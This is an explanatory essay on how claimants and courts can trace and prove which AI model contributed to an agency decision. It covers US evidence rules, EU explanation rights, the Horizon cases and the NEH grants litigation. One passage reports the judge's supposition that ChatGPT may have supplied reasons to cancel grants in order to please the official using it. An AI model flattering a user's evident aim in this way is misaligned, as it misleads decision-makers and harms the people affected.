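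An agency can test how much its caseworkers' signatures add by putting, say, 50 fictional claims with wrongly low ratings into the normal workload, each with a letter that reveals the error. If caseworkers correct 40 of the ratings, their signatures are a real check, but if they correct only 5, the scorer is in effect making the decisions. This test is more informative than the rate at which caseworkers agree with the scorer, which may be high because the scorer is usually right.

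## What would a court need as proof?

The claimant in the benefit case has a refusal letter that a caseworker signed. To challenge the models' part in the refusal, the claimant has to learn that the agency used AI, obtain the records, persuade a court to accept them and show that they affect the outcome. Plaintiffs in a recent American case took a year to do all of this.

### Finding out about the AI

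In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Grantees received form letters bearing the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. One version cited the President's agenda and did not mention AI.

Judge McMahon (2026) wrote in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that two young officials from DOGE, the White House's cost-cutting unit, had chosen the grants. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for a yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters. One of the plaintiffs, the scholarly federation ACLS, lists a spreadsheet of 1,162 such descriptions among its exhibits. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT.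 DOGE staff put McDonald's name on the letters, and he did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

None of this was in the government's first administrative record, the file an agency gives the court to show the materials behind its decision. That file held 27 documents. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that it could not be the whole record, and the government then produced about 3,700 more. Before discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, McMahon had found that the plaintiffs were unlikely to prove that DOGE acted without legal authority. The fuller record enabled them to win that claim.

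American courts usually review an agency's decision on the administrative record alone, and allow discovery only if there is reason to doubt the record. In the benefit case, the summary and the rating clearly belong in the record, because the caseworker considered them. The agency could argue that the router's log does not belong there, because nobody looked at it before signing the refusal. The claimant could answer with McMahon's reasoning that a court cannot review a decision from a file that does not show how the agency made it. In England, a public body facing judicial review has a duty of candour, which requires it to explain its reasoning even if the claimant has not asked the right question.

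### Rights to an explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an agency makes a significant decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a caseworker signed the decision. The agency must explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. But it could describe an extractor, a summariser and a scorer without saying which model wrote the summary. The right depends on high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, so it may have little effect before December 2027.

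Data protection law already offers something similar. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid this duty by arguing that its caseworkers decide. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it. The rating of 41 may qualify if the agency's caseworkers nearly always follow the scorer.

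The same court explained in February 2025 what the person should receive. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. An explanation might be acceptable if it showed how far different personal data would have changed the result.

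The ruling does not mention model versions, but the words "actually applied" help the claimant. Suppose the integrator adds the doctor's remark about standing to the summary, reruns the scorer in October and gets a rating of 55. If Company D has replaced the scorer since March, the 55 shows how the new version treats the claim, but the version that produced the 41 might have treated it differently. An agency therefore can't honestly give this kind of explanation unless it knows which version produced the original rating.

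### Trade secrets and state secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that national law may not let a trade secret automatically defeat a request for access. A company that claims secrecy has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. This procedure is well suited to disclosing a model's version, since a judge could read the log in private and release only the line that identifies the version.

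An American court dealt with secrecy differently in 2017. The Houston school district had used scores from EVAAS, software made by SAS, to decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS kept its method secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The judge let SAS keep its trade secret but allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, because they had no way to check whether their scores were right. Under this approach, an agency can buy a secret system but risks being unable to act on its results.

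Governments also keep their own secrets. The Dutch state refused to disclose the risk model in SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020 a court in The Hague said it therefore could not check the state's account of how SyRI worked. It ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life.

Secrecy is much harder to overcome in military cases. The US government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1953 when three widows sought the report on a military air crash. If a judge accepts the claim, the evidence stays out of the case, however important it is. The widows never obtained the report through that lawsuit. It became public decades later, and it described maintenance failures but revealed little about secret equipment. Relatives of the children who died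 in Minab would probably face the same privilege if they asked an American court for Maven's logs. The AI Act's right to an explanation does not cover military systems.

### Getting the log accepted

Adjudicators at US Social Security Administration hearings and in English benefit tribunals can consider material that a court would exclude. Stricter evidence rules apply if the claimant sues the integrator, or if a prosecutor accuses the claimant of fraud.

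In a US federal court, a party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the party do this for a machine's output by describing the process and showing that the process produces an accurate result. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to provide this evidence in a written certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for a copy of electronic data, and experts usually compare hashes to show that the copy matches the original.

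An engineer at the integrator could therefore certify that its software accurately records the model names it receives. The certificate would not cover which weights Company B was running under the name "summary-small". Company B is not a party to the case, so the claimant would need a court order to get that evidence.

Authenticity is also a lower bar than reliability. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, from the judges' committee that drafts changes to these rules, Furman (2026) stresses that a certificate under Rule 902(13) does not show that a machine's conclusion is right. For conclusions, courts look to Rule 702 on expert witnesses, which requires the party to show that an opinion is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied.

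| Evidence | Offered to prove | Main rule | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The integrator's log | Which model name came back | 901(b)(9) or 902(13) | Which weights had that name |
| A copy of the log | That it matches the original | 902(14) | Whether the original was accurate |
| The rating of 41 | What the caseworker saw | 901 | Whether the rating was right |
| The rating of 41 | That the claimant can work | 702, if an expert relies on it | Which rule applies without an expert |
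| A test of the summary's style | That the small model wrote it | 702 | How often the test is wrong about one text |

### What Rule 707 would change

The committee drafted a new Rule 707 because of the gap in the fourth row. A party might offer an AI system's conclusion through a witness who only ran the system, and Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that evidence. Under the draft, the conclusion would have to meet the same standards as an expert's opinion. Critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

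The draft would apply to the scorer's rating if the agency used the rating to prove that the claimant can work. Under the revised draft of May 2026, the agency would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the rating. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough only in exceptional circumstances. The agency would also have to give notice before the trial. The draft would not apply to the log, which records events and contains no opinion.

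The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge should usually consider, and two of the items bear directly on tracing. The first is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. If the new version of the scorer is much stricter than the old one, a study of the old version is little help in judging a rating from the new one, so the agency would have to show which version it had used. The second is what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An agency that wanted to rely on its scorer in court would then have a reason to keep the logs that no statute clearly requires.

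That incentive is years away at best. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

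On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not advance it. The new text would need another round of public comment, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years. LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, says in its submission *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

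The draft has also raised doubts about Rule 901(b)(9), since a system that meets the standards of Rule 707 would automatically satisfy the older rule. Some people want to abolish Rule 901(b)(9), and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines that proposal. Abolishing it could make ordinary logs harder to authenticate. They contain no expert conclusion, so Rule 707 would not cover them, and Rule 901(b)(9) is the most natural way to authenticate them.

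The committee is holding a separate draft on deepfakes in reserve. Under it, a claimant who alleged that the agency had used generative AI to fabricate the log would first have to produce evidence of this. The agency would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic. Ontario is moving faster on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported in November that the province's draft civil rules cover both, and that the text was due that month.

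### England's presumption and the Horizon cases

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Parliament once required prosecutors to prove that a computer was operating properly before they used its records, but repealed that requirement in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical.

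The presumption is convenient when nobody seriously doubts the machine, but it works badly when only one side can examine how the machine works. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting after Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the state-owned Post Office, showed shortfalls in their branches. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of them. The defendants could rarely produce evidence of a fault because that evidence was in Fujitsu's records.

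In a civil case, 555 claimants eventually got access to those records. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so many times. The judge, Peter Fraser, assessed three versions of Horizon separately. He called the original, which ran until about 2010, "not remotely robust", found its replacement only slightly better, and considered the version introduced in 2017 far more robust. The judgment was therefore much more useful to someone with a shortfall from 2008 than to someone with one from 2018.

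The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. The Ministry of Justice began reviewing the presumption in January 2025 by asking how criminal courts should handle evidence from software. It proposed to leave out material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages and photographs. A log of model calls would be hard to classify under that distinction because it looks like a simple recording, but the accuracy of the model name in it depends on the software that supplied the name.

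If the presumption applied to the benefit case, the claimant would first have to find some evidence of a fault. The summary itself might be enough, because anyone can compare it with the doctor's letter. A wrong version name in the log would not be visible in this way.

### How precisely courts identify the system

A New Jersey appeals court went further than most courts towards requiring disclosure of a model's exact identity. After a robbery in 2019, a search by the state's facial recognition unit found no match. Detectives then sent video to the New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. His lawyers asked for the software's name, maker and algorithm version number, among other things. In 2023 the court ruled that Arteaga was entitled to information about the program's identity, design and operation, because without it he could not test how reliable the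 match was. The software's identity was an obvious part of his defence because the two searches had given different results.

| Case | How precisely the court identified the system | Did the outcome turn on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities grants, 2026 | "ChatGPT", with no model or version in the account of the screening | No |
| Houston teachers, 2017 | The product, EVAAS, whose method stayed secret | No, the secrecy itself supported the claim |
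| Horizon civil case, 2019 | Separate findings on three versions | Partly, because their reliability differed |
| Arteaga, 2023 | Not yet known, so the court ordered disclosure | Yes, the ruling was about access to this information |

In the grants case, the government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, writing that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared a grant. The judge held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She would have reached the same result whichever version of ChatGPT had answered.

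Knowing the version would have helped test one remark in the judgment. McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them to please him. An expert with the right version could have tested this, for example by asking it the opposite question about the same grants. Nobody needed to, because the spreadsheet preserved the prompt and the answers, which plainly showed how the government had used them. The answers included a "yes" for a museum's whale skeleton and another for recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

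### If the agency is responsible anyway

A strong objection to tracing at all is that public law usually holds the agency responsible whichever model ran, and the grants ruling supports it. England's Court of Appeal took a similar view in a 2020 case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The software's maker would not reveal the details needed to check it for racial or sexual bias. The court accepted that the company might have commercial reasons for this but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves about bias, because their equality duty was "non-delegable".

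The objection is even stronger in a benefit appeal. Tribunals in Britain and administrative judges in the United States can usually decide a disability claim afresh, so the claimant can show the judge the sentence about standing in the doctor's letter. If the judge believes the doctor, the claimant may win the benefit without proving anything about a model. A lawyer who instead spent months pursuing Company B's logs would serve the client badly.

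This objection is right for most individual appeals, and it is a reason not to make claimants prove which model ran. But someone may still need to know, because the objection holds only if somebody noticed the error and appealed, the dispute involves only the claimant and the agency, and the evidence needed for a fresh decision still exists.

### Where the model's identity decides something

Most people who receive a wrong refusal never appeal. To find them, the agency or a court needs to know which claims the fault could have affected. This was easy in the grants case because the spreadsheets listed every grant with ChatGPT's answer. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that the government had cancelled because of their supposed link to DEI. Her order to withdraw the cancellations covered a class of about 1,400 grantees, according to the Authors Guild (2026), another of the plaintiffs. The grantees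 may need a separate lawsuit to get the money.

In the benefit case, no such list exists without the routing log. If the agency refused 20,000 claims in March and the router sent a tenth of the letters to the small model, about 2,000 refusals need review. An agency that cannot identify those 2,000 has to reopen all 20,000 or leave the errors in place. At two hours per claim, reopening all of them takes 36,000 more hours than reopening only the 2,000.

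A court can order such a list. In a private lawsuit in July 2025, a federal judge in California told the hiring-software company Workday to name the employers that had switched on a particular AI feature, so that lawyers could work out which job applicants the feature might have screened.

If the agency wants a supplier, such as the integrator or Company B, to pay for reopening those claims, it also has to show whose product failed. Company B would blame the scorer, and Company D would blame the summary. A court that holds the agency responsible to the claimant has no reason to settle that dispute, so the agency would need its own evidence.

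Proof of a known defect raises a more delicate question. Say that Company B admits in November that its small model drops remarks about standing from 30 percent of the letters that contain one, and that the large model does so in 2 percent. Of 1,000 such letters, the small model receives 100 and drops the remark from 30, while the large model receives 900 and drops it from 18. The chance that a summary without the remark came from the small model is therefore

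30 / (30 + 18) = 62.5 percent.

This is above the civil standard of more likely than not, even though the small model handles only one letter in ten. But courts are wary of such arithmetic. In a Massachusetts case from 1945, a bus forced Betty Smith's car off course at night, and she did not see whose bus it was. Only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The court held that the mathematical chances perhaps favoured her claim, but "this was not enough".

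The claimant's position is somewhat better than Smith's, because the licence showed only which company's buses usually used the street, whereas the missing remark is a feature of this particular summary and is what the defect would produce. A judge might accept the calculation if Company B's tests used similar letters. But a log entry identifying the model that wrote the summary would prove the point directly, without statistical evidence.

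### When the records are gone

A court can sometimes hold a party responsible for losing evidence. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve electronic records begins when a party should expect a lawsuit. If the party carelessly loses them and they can't be replaced, the judge may act to repair the harm to the other side. To tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, the judge must first find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

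If the claimant's appeal of 15 May led to a federal lawsuit, the agency could be at fault for letting its logs expire on 3 September. An automatic deletion that nobody remembered to stop would look careless rather than deliberate, so the claimant would probably not get the presumption. Company B would be even safer, because it deleted its log before it had any reason to expect a dispute.

In a worse example from the Horizon cases, a barrister advising the Post Office warned it in writing in 2013 after hearing that someone had given an instruction to shred the minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults. The Court of Appeal discussed this advice when it quashed the 39 convictions. If the Post Office had destroyed every record of the faults, the presumption that computers work would have protected it from the consequences.

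Under the EU's new directive on defective products, if a company does not disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive applies to products, including software, that come on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a claimant whose only loss was a benefit payment could not use it.

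Losing Company B's log could matter most to people who never appealed. If the company ran two versions under the name "summary-small" in March and later finds the defect in only one, the agency would have to review every refusal that followed a summary by either version.
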